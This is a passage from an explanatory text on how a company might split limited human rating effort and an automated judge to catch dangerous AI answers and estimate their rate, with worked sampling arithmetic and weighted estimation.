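If 1% of the month's 10,000 answers are dangerous, a random sample of 600 contains about six of them and a random sample of 200 about two. Suppose each rater notices half of the dangerous answers they read, independently of the others. One rater per answer on the 600 would find about three. Three raters per answer on the 200 would find about 1.75, even if one rater's objection were enough to flag an answer. Using one rater per answer finds more, but it still misses about 97 of the month's 100 dangerous answers.

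The judge is more useful here as a filter. Suppose a judge with a low threshold flags 500 answers, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. If one professional reads each flagged answer, they would find about 40 of those 80. A second reading of 100 flagged answers would find about four more. Using those 100 labels on unflagged answers instead would probably find none, because only 20 of the 9,500 are dangerous. To find dangerous answers, the company should therefore have someone read every flagged answer once before paying for second readings.

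It should still check some unflagged answers at random to learn what the judge misses. Even if 100 of them all turn out to be safe, as many as 3% of all the unflagged answers, or about 280, could still be dangerous.

The flagged answers alone can't be used to estimate how common dangerous answers are. Kim's method allows answers to have different chances of selection, if the company knows those chances and weights the labels accordingly. If professionals read all 500 flagged answers and 100 of the other 9,500, each flagged answer counts once and each of the 100 counts 95 times. One dangerous answer among those 100 would raise the estimated rate by almost one percentage point, so a company that needs a precise rate would have to read many more unflagged answers.
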